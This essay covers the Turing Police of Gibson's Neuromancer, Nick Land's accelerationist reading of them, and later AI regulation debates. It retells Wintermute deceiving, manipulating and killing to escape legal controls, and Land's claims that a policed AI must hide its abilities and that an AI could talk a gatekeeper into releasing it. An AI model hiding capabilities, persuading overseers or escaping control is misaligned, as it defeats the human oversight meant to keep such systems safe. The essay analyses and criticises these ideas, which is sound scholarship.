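# The Turing Police: William Gibson's image of policing AI autonomy and its later uses

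## What the Turing Police do in Neuromancer

The Turing Police are an international agency in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a science fiction novel about a computer break-in. Their job is to stop artificial intelligences from becoming smarter or freer than the law allows. The agency, formally called the Turing Registry, keeps a register of AIs and sends out armed agents. The police fail in the novel, and the AI they are after gets what it wants, though people often use their name as shorthand for control that works. University course notes titled *Neuromancer Part 2* trace the name to Alan Turing, the early computer researcher who devised the Turing test of machine intelligence. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land retold the story with the police as the enemy, and writers on AI regulation have since borrowed the name for real and proposed rules.

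### The break-in

The main character, Case, is a 24-year-old hacker. His last employers caught him stealing and damaged his nervous system, so he can no longer enter cyberspace, the shared visual world through which hackers in the novel reach other people's data. A former soldier who calls himself Armitage pays a clinic in Chiba, Japan, to repair him. In return, Case must do a job for him, and to keep Case loyal, Armitage has had sacs of poison placed in Case's arteries, where they are slowly dissolving.

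Case and Molly, a hired fighter, steal a recording of McCoy Pauley, the dead hacker who trained Case. Pauley was nicknamed "the Dixie Flatline" after an AI's defences stopped his brain. He survived that but later died of a bad heart. The recording, a cassette held by the media company Sense/Net, preserves his skills and habits of speech. It can talk and break into computers, and much of what the reader learns about how the world treats AIs comes from it.

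Armitage works for an AI called Wintermute, which belongs to Tessier-Ashpool, a reclusive family that runs itself as a corporation. Most of the family lie in frozen sleep in the Villa Straylight, at one end of an orbiting resort named Freeside. Wintermute's mainframe is in Berne. The family's second AI, in Rio de Janeiro, is the one whose defences flatlined Pauley. Case learns only late in the book that it is called Neuromancer. Wintermute describes itself to Case as something like one lobe of a divided brain, and the break-in is meant to join it to Neuromancer. Wintermute also created Armitage. It reached a catatonic colonel named Corto through a small computer in a French hospital and built a new personality over what was left of his old one.

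### How the law holds an AI down

Gibson never sets out the control system in one place. The reader pieces it together from street talk, the Flatline's opinions and what three agents tell Case while threatening to shoot him, none of which is a formal statement of the law.

The Turing Police limit how intelligent an AI can be, but the limit is not low. Case tells Molly that some AIs are hardly brighter than dogs, while the best are "as smart as the Turing heat is willing to let 'em get". Most of the bright ones are military, and AIs produce the "ice", the defensive software that guards valuable data and can kill an intruder. The law therefore allows clever and lethal machines, but not machines that try to raise their own intelligence. According to the Flatline, an AI may work hard and buy itself time to write cookbooks, but Turing will wipe it the nanosecond it starts looking for ways to make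 itself smarter. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work that produces more capable AI, which then does that work better.

The same speech contains the novel's best-known line on the subject: "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." The Flatline does not explain the device. The agents later plan to erase his own recording with a "pulse weapon", so presumably the shotgun is something similar, permanently attached. The shotgun never fires in the book. It is meant to fire when a machine starts improving itself, but that requires somebody to notice, and nobody noticed Wintermute's long preparations. Some twenty years before the break-in, Wintermute watched someone lose a key it would one day need, induced an eight-year-old boy to hide the key in a drawer, and then killed the boy so that nobody else would find it.

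The novelist Rudy Rucker (2023) thinks the metaphor has aged badly for a different reason. He points out that present-day AIs are techniques running in many machines and cloud processes at once, so there is no single target to aim at. This is a fair objection to the Flatline's image, but Gibson partly makes the same point in the novel. When Case first talks to Wintermute, it tells him that he is confusing the mainframe in Berne with the entity, and by the end of the novel there is no single machine to target.

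Registration seems to be the most effective part of the system, at least in theory. After Pauley ran into a cube of unusually dense ice above Rio, his computer looked it up and found an AI on the Turing Registry, with a French-owned mainframe. The Finn, a dealer in stolen software, leaves the room with Wintermute's name on a scrap of paper and returns ten minutes later with its registry numbers, location and owner. Anyone with the right contacts can learn who owns an AI and where its hardware is, but finding out what the AI is doing is harder.

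Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its mainframe and basic software. The Flatline finds this funny, comparing it to someone owning your brain and everything you know while "your thoughts have Swiss citizenship". Citizenship seems to give Wintermute only the right to a trial, since the agents want Case to testify at one in Geneva. Gibson doesn't explain how an AI can apparently be both a defendant and something the police may wipe in a nanosecond.

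Ownership also makes the rule harder to apply. The Flatline says it cannot see how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. When Case first hears that Wintermute is backing Armitage, he objects that AIs "aren't allowed any autonomy", so the corporation must be giving the orders. He wrongly assumes that the legal ban prevents AIs from acting independently, when the corporation's owners are mostly asleep.

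Turing law also applies to people. Case is charged with "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence", which means conspiring to increase an AI's intelligence or freedom beyond its permitted limit. Criminalising this makes sense in the plot because Wintermute cannot get loose without human help. The law deters hackers too. When Molly asks Case why they are not fascinated by AIs, his reasons include the "Turing cops", a phrase Land later adopted. The agency's authority extends to recorded people, and its agents remark that Sense/Net is already in some trouble for having owned the Flatline.

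### The investigation and the arrest

A set of patents puts the agents on the trail. To get Case repaired, Wintermute gave the Chiba clinic a procedure that nobody else had, and the clinic's owner applied for seven basic patents on it. The operator of a back-street surgery soon held a controlling interest in three major medical research consortiums. The agent Michèle tells Case that this reversed the usual order of things and attracted attention, and she suggests it may have been Wintermute's first mistake. The police noticed a medical advance in a place that could not have produced it, rather than catching the AI thinking forbidden thoughts.

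From there the agents relied on ordinary detective work. They traced Case to the Sprawl, the vast city of the American east coast, lost him, and caught up as he was leaving for Istanbul. Working backwards, they connected him with a riot at Sense/Net that had covered the theft of the recording and killed fourteen people. Sense/Net ran an inventory for them and found Pauley missing. The trail in Istanbul was easy to follow because Molly had threatened and insulted Armitage's contact in the Turkish secret police. The agents were already waiting when the team reached Freeside, disguised as rich young French holidaymakers, with surgery to hide their age.

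Case returns to his hotel room one morning, hung over, and finds three Turing agents, Michèle, Roland and Pierre. Michèle has a pistol. They strip him, search the seams of his clothes and question him. Pierre is hostile and Roland is kind, which Case recognises as a good cop, bad cop routine. They tell him Armitage is already in custody and offer him a choice of extradition to Switzerland, where he would be a pawn in the trial of an AI, or to the Sprawl, where a court can convict him over the fourteen deaths.

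Case asks whether they have any jurisdiction in Freeside, and whether the local security force should be present. Roland drops his friendly manner and says the treaties behind "our arm of the Registry" allow a great deal of flexibility, "and we create flexibility, in situations where it is ...". Michèle then tells Case that he will come to Geneva and testify or they will kill him on the spot, with no further mention of a choice of courts or a judge.

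Between those two statements, Michèle makes the speech that readers tend to remember. She calls Case worse than a fool and says he has no care for his species. "For thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons," she tells him, and only now can anyone make one. She asks what his price would be for helping this thing to free itself and grow. This is the only argument the police offer for what they do, and it concerns what an unbound AI might become. She does not accuse Wintermute of anything it has already done, although it has done a great deal by then.

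Case gives in and gets dressed. The agents walk him across the hotel's roof meadow towards a ship bound for Geneva, with Michèle's gun hidden under a jacket. As they cross an iron bridge, one of Freeside's small security drones drops out of the artificial sky and its propeller takes off the top of Pierre's skull. Michèle fires at it while lying on her back, but the drone hits the railing, crumples and sweeps her over the edge to her death. Roland chases Case into the trees, where moments later a gardening robot falls on him and kills him.

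Wintermute, appearing to Case as the Finn, is unapologetic. It says that it had to kill the agents and that they would have killed Case without thinking twice. After Michèle's ultimatum, Case has no grounds to call that a lie. Wintermute repeats her word "demon" with a grin and says it doesn't much matter.

The three agents try to arrest Case, Wintermute's accomplice, inside a space station full of machines that Wintermute can operate. They have prepared for Case and Molly, and their detective work is excellent, but nothing in the scene suggests that they have considered how Wintermute might respond. Armitage, whom they claimed to be holding, is soon aboard a yacht giving orders. The Flatline warns that many more agents will arrive in force, but none arrive in time to stop Case's attack on Tessier-Ashpool's defences, which begins with a Chinese military virus that needs about six hours to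 work.

### What Wintermute cannot do for itself

Wintermute can kill three police officers in under a minute, but its physical power is limited. It can control electronic locks, telephones, drones and video screens, but opening an old-fashioned mechanical lock takes a robot on the spot or a person with a pick. It needs Molly because the Tessier-Ashpools have filled their villa with antiques, including such locks.

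The last barrier is a password, which someone must speak aloud to a jewelled mechanical head in a room at the core of Straylight at the moment when Case and the virus break through the ice. If either half of the operation fails, nothing happens. Wintermute does not know the word and cannot learn it. "I am that which knoweth not the word," it tells Case. Even if Case found out the word and told Wintermute, it still could not know it, because the block is in the wiring. It is not entirely clear who put the block there. The Flatline mentions "hard-wired shackles" together with Turing, which suggests a legal requirement, but the person who knows the word is 3Jane, the one member of the family awake in the villa, so in practice the owner controls the restraint.

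The trouble also began with the owners. Wintermute says it acts under a compulsion, like a salmon swimming upstream, and has thought at great length about the reason without finding it. 3Jane provides most of the explanation. Her mother, Marie-France Tessier, commissioned both AIs and imagined the family living in symbiosis with them as an immortal hive, in which the machines would make the corporation's conscious decisions. Marie-France's husband, Ashpool, could not accept this and strangled her. Near the end, Case infers that Marie-France must have built into Wintermute the drive to free itself and unite with its counterpart, and the story gives little support for any other explanation.

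Wintermute carries out a dead woman's design, against the wishes of the husband who killed her and in breach of a law she must have known about. The usual summary, in which a machine grows too clever and decides to escape, is therefore inaccurate. The other AI, Neuromancer, resists the union and traps Case for a time in a simulated beach hut with the likeness of his murdered girlfriend. It appears there as a boy and takes up Michèle's demon metaphor, telling Case that to call up a demon, you must learn its name.

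### The union and its aftermath

Case escapes and reaches the villa. After he and Molly alternately persuade and threaten her, 3Jane says the word, and Case rides the virus through the last of the ice. Wintermute and Neuromancer merge into one mind, which explains through the jewelled head that it has altered the Turing records and removed all evidence of the crime. This is the agency's most complete humiliation, because an AI has rewritten the register meant to keep track of AIs.

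The entity keeps its bargains. The poison leaves Case's blood, and he and Molly find large sums in Swiss accounts. Some time later the entity appears on the screen in his hotel room, again with the Finn's face, and says that it is no longer Wintermute but the matrix, the whole of cyberspace. Case asks whether it runs the world now, and whether it is God. It answers that things aren't different, things are things. It is interested in company, and in recordings from the 1970s it has found transmissions from another of its own kind, in the Centauri system. The ending neither confirms nor refutes Michèle's fear for the species, since Case goes back to work and has only the entity's word for what it intends.

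In the sequel *Count Zero* (1986), set seven years later, the single mind has broken up, though not through any action by the Turing Police. Hackers meet powerful presences in cyberspace that behave as the spirits of Haitian Vodou and make deals with people. One lonely fragment, left in the old Tessier-Ashpool computers in orbit, makes small works of art from the family's rubbish. *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988) gives the reason for the breakup. After the mind became aware of its counterpart at Centauri, its centre failed and the pieces took whatever forms suited them.

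## Turing cops in Nick Land, the CCRU and accelerationism

Nick Land took up Gibson's story and sided with Wintermute. In the early 1990s he lectured in philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant became the central figures in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, a group of theorists who read cyberpunk novels alongside French philosophy. Warwick's official position, according to the art magazine Spike, is that the CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist". Land resigned in 1998. Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier write in their introduction to Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011) that he outraged Marxists in particular, because he wanted to speed up capitalism's destruction of society, which they wanted to criticise. People now call this accelerationism, the view that technological and market processes should go faster, or that nobody can hold them back.

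### The cops in "Meltdown"

Land's *Meltdown*, which began as a talk in 1994, is short and written with the intensity of a film trailer. Land describes trade and technology as locked into a self-reinforcing process in which "markets learn to manufacture intelligence" and politics grows more paranoid as it tries to take control. He lists dates from 1500 to 2011, with shrinking gaps between them, and says they fit a logistic curve, though he doesn't say what the curve measures. He predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

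Land introduces the Turing cops early. He traces politics to a Greek inheritance of patriarchal families, fixed identities and slavery, and calls the result "anti-cyberian police activity". AI enters this world as "a feminized alien grasped as property", chained up in "Asimov-ROM". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have built-in laws of obedience, and a computer cannot overwrite ROM (read-only memory), so Asimov-ROM is obedience that the machine cannot edit. Wintermute's wired-in ignorance of the password is a restraint of this kind. Land writes that the AI surfaces with the Turing cops "already waiting", and so "has to be cunning from the start".

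In the novel, Wintermute schemes for about twenty years before any agent suspects it, so the police are responding to a conspiracy already under way. In Land's reading, the police come first and the AI's deceit is an adaptation to them. The novel gives this reading some support, since every AI in it is built with an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead.

Land brings the cops back when he compares two kinds of AI. Expert systems, which follow rules that programmers wrote down, are safely contained. Connectionist systems, now usually called neural networks, adjust their own connections as they learn, and "no one knows what to expect" from them. The Turing cops therefore have to plan for a mind waking up in the networks as reactor engineers plan for a core meltdown, in which a reaction feeds itself until no one can stop it. Land takes this danger seriously, calling it "reason enough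 for anxiety". He more or less accepts what Michèle fears about an unbound AI, but sides with the AI. His technical bet was also a good one, because today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and developers discover much of what these systems can do by testing them.

Later Land casts the reader as a drug-addicted sex worker in Los Angeles with implanted mirrored lenses like Molly's. "You have just iced three Turing cops", he writes, and he calls the pistol "highly cinematic". The number presumably comes from Gibson's novel, where Wintermute kills three of them, but Land makes the killer human. He gives no reason for the shooting, and the word "cinematic" suggests he knew he was writing a film scene.

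In another piece from the 1990s, Land lets the Turing police succeed for a time. Turing security freezes machine intelligence, and the human story continues under its protection until Wintermute arrives from the future to correct the problem.

### Wintermutation and the Human Security System

"Wintermutation" appears once in "Meltdown", undefined, in a list of names for a leaderless revolt against authority. The list also includes "Kuang contagion", named after the Chinese virus in the novel, and "lesbian vampirism". The word seems to mean dismantling a system of control from inside, as Wintermute does, through disguises, hired hands and small manipulations, with no headquarters to raid. Others in the group used it too, including Mark Fisher, later a well-known cultural critic, whose Warwick thesis, Fisher (1999), has a section headed "Wintermutation: Neuromancer as Sorcerous Narrative".

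The revolt targets the Human Security System, Land's term for all the political and cultural arrangements that keep humans in charge. The term, which Plant and Land also used in a joint essay, covers governments, the family, the community, the nation and the individual self. "Meltdown" adds schools, whose real function, Land says, is to prevent learning. Mackay and Brassier equate the term with his phrase "the torture chamber of organic specificity", which roughly means being trapped as one particular kind of organism. Guariento (2017) describes Land's original project as an escape from this system.

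Land's Turing cops are a much broader group than Gibson's Turing Registry, which is an agency with treaties, files and at least three agents. They include anyone who helps to keep humans in control of anything, from safety engineers to primary school teachers. This breadth makes the claim that they will lose very hard to test, because the success or failure of one agency would prove little about a system that includes all of human society.

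### The argument under the slogans

"Meltdown" does contain an argument, though Land never lays it out. It goes something like this:

1. Politics is mainly the policing of boundaries, such as those between self and other, citizen and foreigner, human and machine.
2. Markets will build machine intelligence whatever politics decides.
3. Political institutions therefore meet AI as an intruder and try to lock it down.
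4. An AI with enemies from the start has to hide what it can do and what it wants.

The conclusion is that the police produce the cunning they are afraid of.

Land argues only for the claim about markets. He says that businesses replace people with machines to save on wages, and that investors gain from this only by following profit wherever it leads, so the owners aren't in control either. He asserts the claim about politics without arguing for it. Elsewhere in the same text he writes that deregulation and the state "arms-race each other into cyberspace", which undercuts the claim because a government in an arms race is building the technology as well as policing it.

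The move from hostile police to a cunning AI is a dramatic device. It requires an AI whose aims conflict with those of its keepers, and which knows they are watching and can act on that knowledge before they notice. In the novel, those aims apparently came from Marie-France Tessier. Land leaves her out and makes the market their source. Whether penalties teach real AI systems to conceal things has to be tested by experiment, and "Meltdown" contains no experiments.

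### Anthropol

By the 2010s, some people who worried about AI had begun to resemble the Turing cops. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on his view that capitalism and AI are fundamentally the same thing, Land remarked on people who had switched from producing machine intelligence to asking which "structures of security" might protect humans from it. In 2015 he taught an eight-session course, "Anthropol: The Future of Human Insecurity", from their point of view. Anthropol is an imaginary global agency that guards humanity against AI.

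The fullest public account of the course seems to be *Anthropol*, an unsigned summary from Book Summaries. It spells the agency "Anthropole" and the economist Tyler Cowen "Tyler Cohen", so it is probably more reliable on the outline of Land's arguments than on his wording.

Anthropol's basic difficulty is that its opponent may be hiding its abilities. Intelligence agencies already assume that a hostile state disguises its strength. Land argues that the problem is worse with AI, because the intelligence Anthropol wants to measure also gives the AI the power to deceive. Turing's test counts a machine as intelligent when it fools a person. An AI on the verge of runaway self-improvement might have every reason to look incapable of it.

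Land argues that Anthropol must act before a superintelligence exists, because if "the threat has already manifested, it is already over", and that the moment when it must act keeps moving earlier. He thinks this is why the *Terminator* films combine killer machines with time travel. By Anthropol's standards, the Turing Police would act far too late.

An agency that reasons like this can never stand down. No observation can reassure it, because an AI that looks weak may be a strong one in disguise. In "Meltdown" Land treated police paranoia as a political sickness, but here he gives the police reasons for it. Anthropol would have limited money and agents, though, and the possibility of disguise doesn't help it choose between suspects. Land accepts that experts disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but replies that the agency must still treat it as a danger of unknown size.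 This doesn't settle how much money or freedom anyone should give up to prevent it.

Land does say where the agency might look. Machine intelligence could emerge as coordinated action without a coordinating centre, and humans could detect it only by noticing coincidences, which they are inclined to dismiss. The agents in *Neuromancer* do notice such clues, starting with seven unusual patents in Chiba. Land also suggests that Google and Facebook may already be primitive artificial intelligences, because the motives of the individuals inside them don't explain what the companies do. The Flatline found it hard to tell an AI's moves from its owner's, and Land suspects that there may be no difference between them.

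The people guarding the AI are another weakness. Land discusses a game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, played an AI that tries to persuade a human gatekeeper, by text alone, to let it out. In the summary, the AI player wins every game, although Yudkowsky has reported losing some. The wins are enough to support Land's point that an AI able to talk its way past a person doesn't need drones. Wintermute needed both persuasion and drones, and 3Jane still had to speak the password.

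The strongest part of the course assumes nothing about machine minds. Land argues that if American safety rules slow American developers even slightly, and Chinese competitors ignore them, the rules are self-defeating. Any army that could build better killing machines has an overwhelming reason to build them. He compares the problem to carbon emissions, with extinction as the possible result, and considers global coordination practically impossible. Gibson avoids the problem by having the treaties already in place when the story begins.

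This is a good reason to expect agreements on AI to be fragile, but a weaker reason to expect all of them to fail. Land's example is nuclear weapons, which he says broke the post-war international order once more than one country had them. Eighty years later, nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them. AI software is easier to copy than a warhead, so the comparison is only somewhat reassuring.

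The last session also considered a quieter future, in which an AI develops within a network of contracts and payments. As the AI became more powerful, it might have more to lose from breaking the network's rules, and so might help to enforce them. This would put it on the side of the police, in contrast to "Meltdown".

### Would a self-improving AI want anything else?

Much of the course is an attack on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is intelligent enough to turn everything, including people, into paperclips.

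Land thinks this is incompatible with an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. Making paperclips doesn't make an AI any smarter. An AI that became superintelligent by improving itself must have had self-improvement as its basic orientation, he argues, which he calls a "will to think", and that leaves no room for paperclips. Anthropol must then either give up the idea of an explosion, which makes AI a gradual problem that people can correct as they go, or keep it and, in Land's view, lose the distinction between what a thing is and what it ought to want, and with it any clear idea of the humanity the agency is supposed to protect.

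Defenders of the thesis reply that Land has confused means with ends. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives a capable AI reason to improve itself, acquire resources and protect the goal from change. An AI built to make paperclips has reason to become smarter because it could then make more paperclips, and that reason is enough to drive an intelligence explosion. It would also resist losing its interest in paperclips, which Yudkowsky illustrates with Gandhi, who would refuse any change that made him value killing. Land discusses these drives in the course and counts them in his favour, but a drive that nearly every AI would share doesn't show what any particular AI's final goal is.

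Land also argues that an intelligence that improves itself will beat one that doesn't, so only the self-improvers will be left. But the paperclip maker improves itself too. Land's argument therefore works only if caring about anything besides self-improvement slows an AI down enough to lose, and if the race never ends. A world government, or a single AI that had already won, could in principle end it.

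Land has an ingenious argument against a single winner. An AI that rewrites its deepest code may easily destroy itself, so it would be wise to experiment on a copy. If the experiment works, there are now two agents, and the older one is in the same position towards the improved one as Anthropol is towards AI, so Wintermute would need its own Turing Police. This is a reason to doubt that one AI could improve indefinitely and remain one AI, but it doesn't show that the winners would value only intelligence.

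This dispute wouldn't trouble Michèle, since her agency doesn't ask why an AI wants to be smarter. It matters more to someone deciding whether to side with Wintermute, because on Land's view the surviving AIs are at least devoted to thinking, while on Bostrom's they may be devoted to making paperclips.

### From "it will happen" to "it should"

Even if nobody can police AI for long, it doesn't follow that anybody should welcome this, though Land often writes as if it did. The philosopher Reza Negarestani makes this objection in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic in Triple Ampersand. He calls Land's inference a "conversion of inevitability into warrant". Predicting that one intelligence will out-compete another and survive doesn't show that the survivor is right.

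Negarestani's best example concerns Pythia, Land's name for an imagined AI oracle. Land reasons that if people must go through Pythia to get anything they want, then Pythia is what they really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing.

He also complains that Land treats objections as symptoms, a "security reflex" or "primate panic", which lets Land avoid answering them. Calling someone a "Turing cop" for wanting a model tested before release similarly dismisses the proposal without considering whether it is a good one. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land lists among the theory's predictions that "you'll be too slow to deal with it coherently", so a critic's slow reply can be taken as confirming the prediction.

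None of this refutes the forecast itself, and the police may still lose. Negarestani's argument is weaker when he says that intelligence nobody can make intelligible is not intelligence, because this only settles how to use a word and would do little to protect people from an AI like Wintermute. His proposal to build arrangements that keep a process correctable "even when no one is in charge of it" is more useful. He does not side entirely with the police, since he argues that if an AI could bind itself by norms, humans would owe it recognition and could not go on treating it as a tool.

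### Effective accelerationism and the revival of Land

Accelerationism reached Silicon Valley as effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement to a May 2022 post by the Twitter user Beff Jezos, later identified as the engineer Guillaume Verdon. Its followers want AI to advance with no guardrails or gatekeepers, according to DT Next's *The Automation Race*, and call people who worry about AI safety "decels" and "doomers". Mother Jones puts Land first among the movement's academic forerunners. The investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint", as Monica Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*.

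Effective accelerationists mostly took Land's hostility to restraint. Few, if any, seem to use the Turing Police by name, and their usual case against regulation is nearly the opposite of his. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto treats AI regulation as a form of murder (404 Media, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*) because he believes rapid progress will save humanity. That argument is about human lives, and one could check it by counting them. In "Meltdown", regulation is humanity's attempt to save itself, and Land looks forward to that attempt failing. The founders of e/acc are closer to Land, since they disclaimed any special loyalty to biological life.

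Both camps do tend to appeal to inevitability. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects that e/acc's slogan "accelerate or die" presents a choice as a necessity, which is much the same objection Negarestani makes to Land. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) takes the darker arguments more seriously. It considers the accelerationists who accept human extinction insane but says nobody has properly refuted them, and it looks to Land, whom it considers the sharpest of them, for a reply that leaves humans some agency.

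Land became famous again in 2025. Conrad Flynn spent much of an interview with Tucker Carlson talking about him, and Spike lists long articles in Compact, Tablet and the *Financial Times*. Vincent Le's *The no-human future* (2026) argues that both terrorists and technologists have mistaken something Land saw as much darker for a weapon. Some of the attention concerned his politics. After Warwick he became a leading writer of neoreaction, a movement hostile to liberal democracy, and the New Centre for Research & Practice, where he taught, dropped him in 2017 over tweets about Muslims and immigrants, according to Wikipedia's *Nick Land*. The centre has since offered a seminar called *The Trial of Nick Land*, in which the participants serve as the jury until the final session, when they swap places with the accused.

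D'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* reports that Flynn, on Carlson's show, summed up Land's position as "We are building the demons from the Book of Revelation with AI". Michèle tells Case something close to this in the hotel room, so the version of Land's position that reached the largest audience sounded much like the Turing Police. Pesce's *Turing Police* refers to the police by name, but raises the practical worry that businesses will avoid AI rather than risk trouble with regulators.

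## The image in debates on AI regulation, and how far the law resembles it

Pesce is one of a few writers who have applied Gibson's agency to actual or proposed rules, and they disagree about its purpose. One of the earliest, the San Francisco lawyer Curtis Karnow, wanted a Turing Registry that would sell insurance.

### Karnow's registry

Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, expected programs that would book flights, manage power grids and make decisions nobody had told them to make. They would sometimes do damage, and he thought courts would have no good way of deciding who should pay. A court normally holds someone liable only if their contribution to an injury was a "proximate cause", meaning it was close enough to the harm that holding them responsible is fair. Karnow thought failures would come from many programs written by different people, interacting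 briefly and changing as they went, so a judge would be unable to single out a proximate cause.

He proposed a registry instead, and credited *Neuromancer* in a footnote. A developer submits a program, and the registry asks which decisions the program can make alone, how well it responds to remote instructions and how quickly it cancels itself after entering another network. More intelligent programs pose more risk, so their premiums are higher. The registry then inserts an encrypted certificate, and airlines and hotels refuse to deal with programs that lack one. If a certified program blocks out five floors of a hotel at Christmas, "just to play it safe", the registry pays once it establishes that the program was involved, without having to determine who was at fault.

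In the novel, the Turing police wipe any AI that tries to become too intelligent. Under Karnow's scheme, a more intelligent AI just costs more to insure, so a developer with enough money can build anything. Businesses enforce the scheme by refusing uncertified programs, since they would bear the losses. This would probably work well for problems such as overbooked hotels, but Karnow admitted that it might not cover people outside the network, such as a neighbourhood whose lights dim because a program has taken over the power supply. It would be even less use against the loss of the species, which is what Michèle fears, because nobody could calculate the premium or pay the claim.

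Karnow also saw that a program which copies and rewrites itself is hard to certify, and compared the task to "nailing Jell-O to the wall". He therefore wanted to tag the messages that programs send. Gatekeepers at each site would let in only messages with a valid tag, however the program that sent them had changed.

Legal scholars are still working out how to identify AIs and assign liability for the harm they cause. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) start from the question "Which AI Did It?", which is hard to answer when AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes a three-tier registry that would give each agent a unique identifier and offer limited liability as an incentive to register. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for some AI and strict liability for some harms, so that victims of those harms wouldn't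 have to prove fault.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to keep liability based on fault, and he also wants regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which he argues that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone won't make AI safe.

### Real police, or something like them

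Steve Ranger's ITPro article *Why Neuromancer's warnings could shape tomorrow's laws* appeared a few months before the novel's fortieth anniversary in 2024. He welcomed the EU's AI Act, then nearly finished, but thought it unlikely that any country would ever go as far as the novel does and make augmenting an AI a crime. He also thought that human-level AI was years away, most likely decades, and that managers who used AI to cut jobs could do as much damage as any plotting machine. His estimate of decades now looks much too long, while his prediction about the law has held up better.

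Ben Roberts, a communications consultant who has worked for Australian defence companies, had military AI in mind when he wrote *Does Australia need its own Turing Police?* in mid-2024. A few weeks earlier, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published essays predicting superintelligence by the end of the decade. Roberts wanted Australia to treat hostile AI as governments treat the spread of nuclear weapons. His possible measures include sanctions, cyber operations and covert teams that attack data centres and their power supply.

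Roberts's force would be more a sabotage force than a police force, because it would go after other countries' AIs, while Gibson's agents police every AI, whoever owns it. Roberts leaves open whether Australia should spend billions building its own AI. He even wonders whether the best way to disrupt an enemy's AI might be to remove its shackles, which is more or less what the Turing Police arrest Case for.

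In June 2026, Pesce thought that both halves of the Registry were coming into being, and the two events he relied on did happen. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable and Mythos. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls this unprecedented. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow and that rival models could give similar help.

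The other event was a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum for testing. Quartz (2026) also reports the proposal and the export controls. Pesce called the two events the two sides of the Registry, enforcement and regulation, arriving in reverse order.

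Neither has had much effect so far. The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on 30 June, after Pesce had published (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The lunch produced no binding commitments. The executives there offered common standards, which would give their companies a part in writing the rules that govern them, much as if Tessier-Ashpool, which owns the AIs in Gibson's novel, helped write the Turing treaty. Brookings (2026) urged the G7 leaders to accept the offer, but to bring in governments and civil society and make the results enforceable.

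### What goes on the register

New York has the most literal registry. Under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the state has opened registration for large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that these developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks but allows 15 days for most incident reports.

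Gibson's agency registers AIs, but New York registers the companies that develop them, so the Finn could learn only who the developers are from New York's register. Officials should learn from the incident reports what has been going wrong, which they apparently couldn't learn from Gibson's register. However, the reports depend on the company noticing incidents and disclosing them. Tessier-Ashpool might not have noticed, because the family that ran it spent most of its time in cryogenic sleep.

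The EU comes closer to keeping a list of AIs. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company whose model crosses the threshold for "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission publishes a list of such models.

### Where the limit lies

Gibson never says how the Turing Police measure intelligence. Real laws need a measure that companies can check in advance, and most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a company can argue that its own model poses no such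 risk.

Compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures only what goes into training, and because training methods keep improving, the models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Revenue is an even rougher guide to what a model can do. A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, even if they build a dangerous model.

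The alternative is a capability threshold, which depends on what the model can do. In the newsletter article *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) says that Amodei considered limits on research compute in September 2026 but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer and not just for going slowly. But somebody has to measure those capabilities. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule about starting a training run has to rely on a forecast.

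### How a permitted model gets past the limit

Pesce's best argument is that a model can become more capable after it has been measured. He expects three tiers of AI: unregulated, regulated and restricted. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, which is small enough for phones, would be unregulated. But a developer can put it in a harness, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Pesce thinks that Gemma 4 in the right harness might come close to a model from the tier above, although its weights, the numbers that training produces, would be the same.

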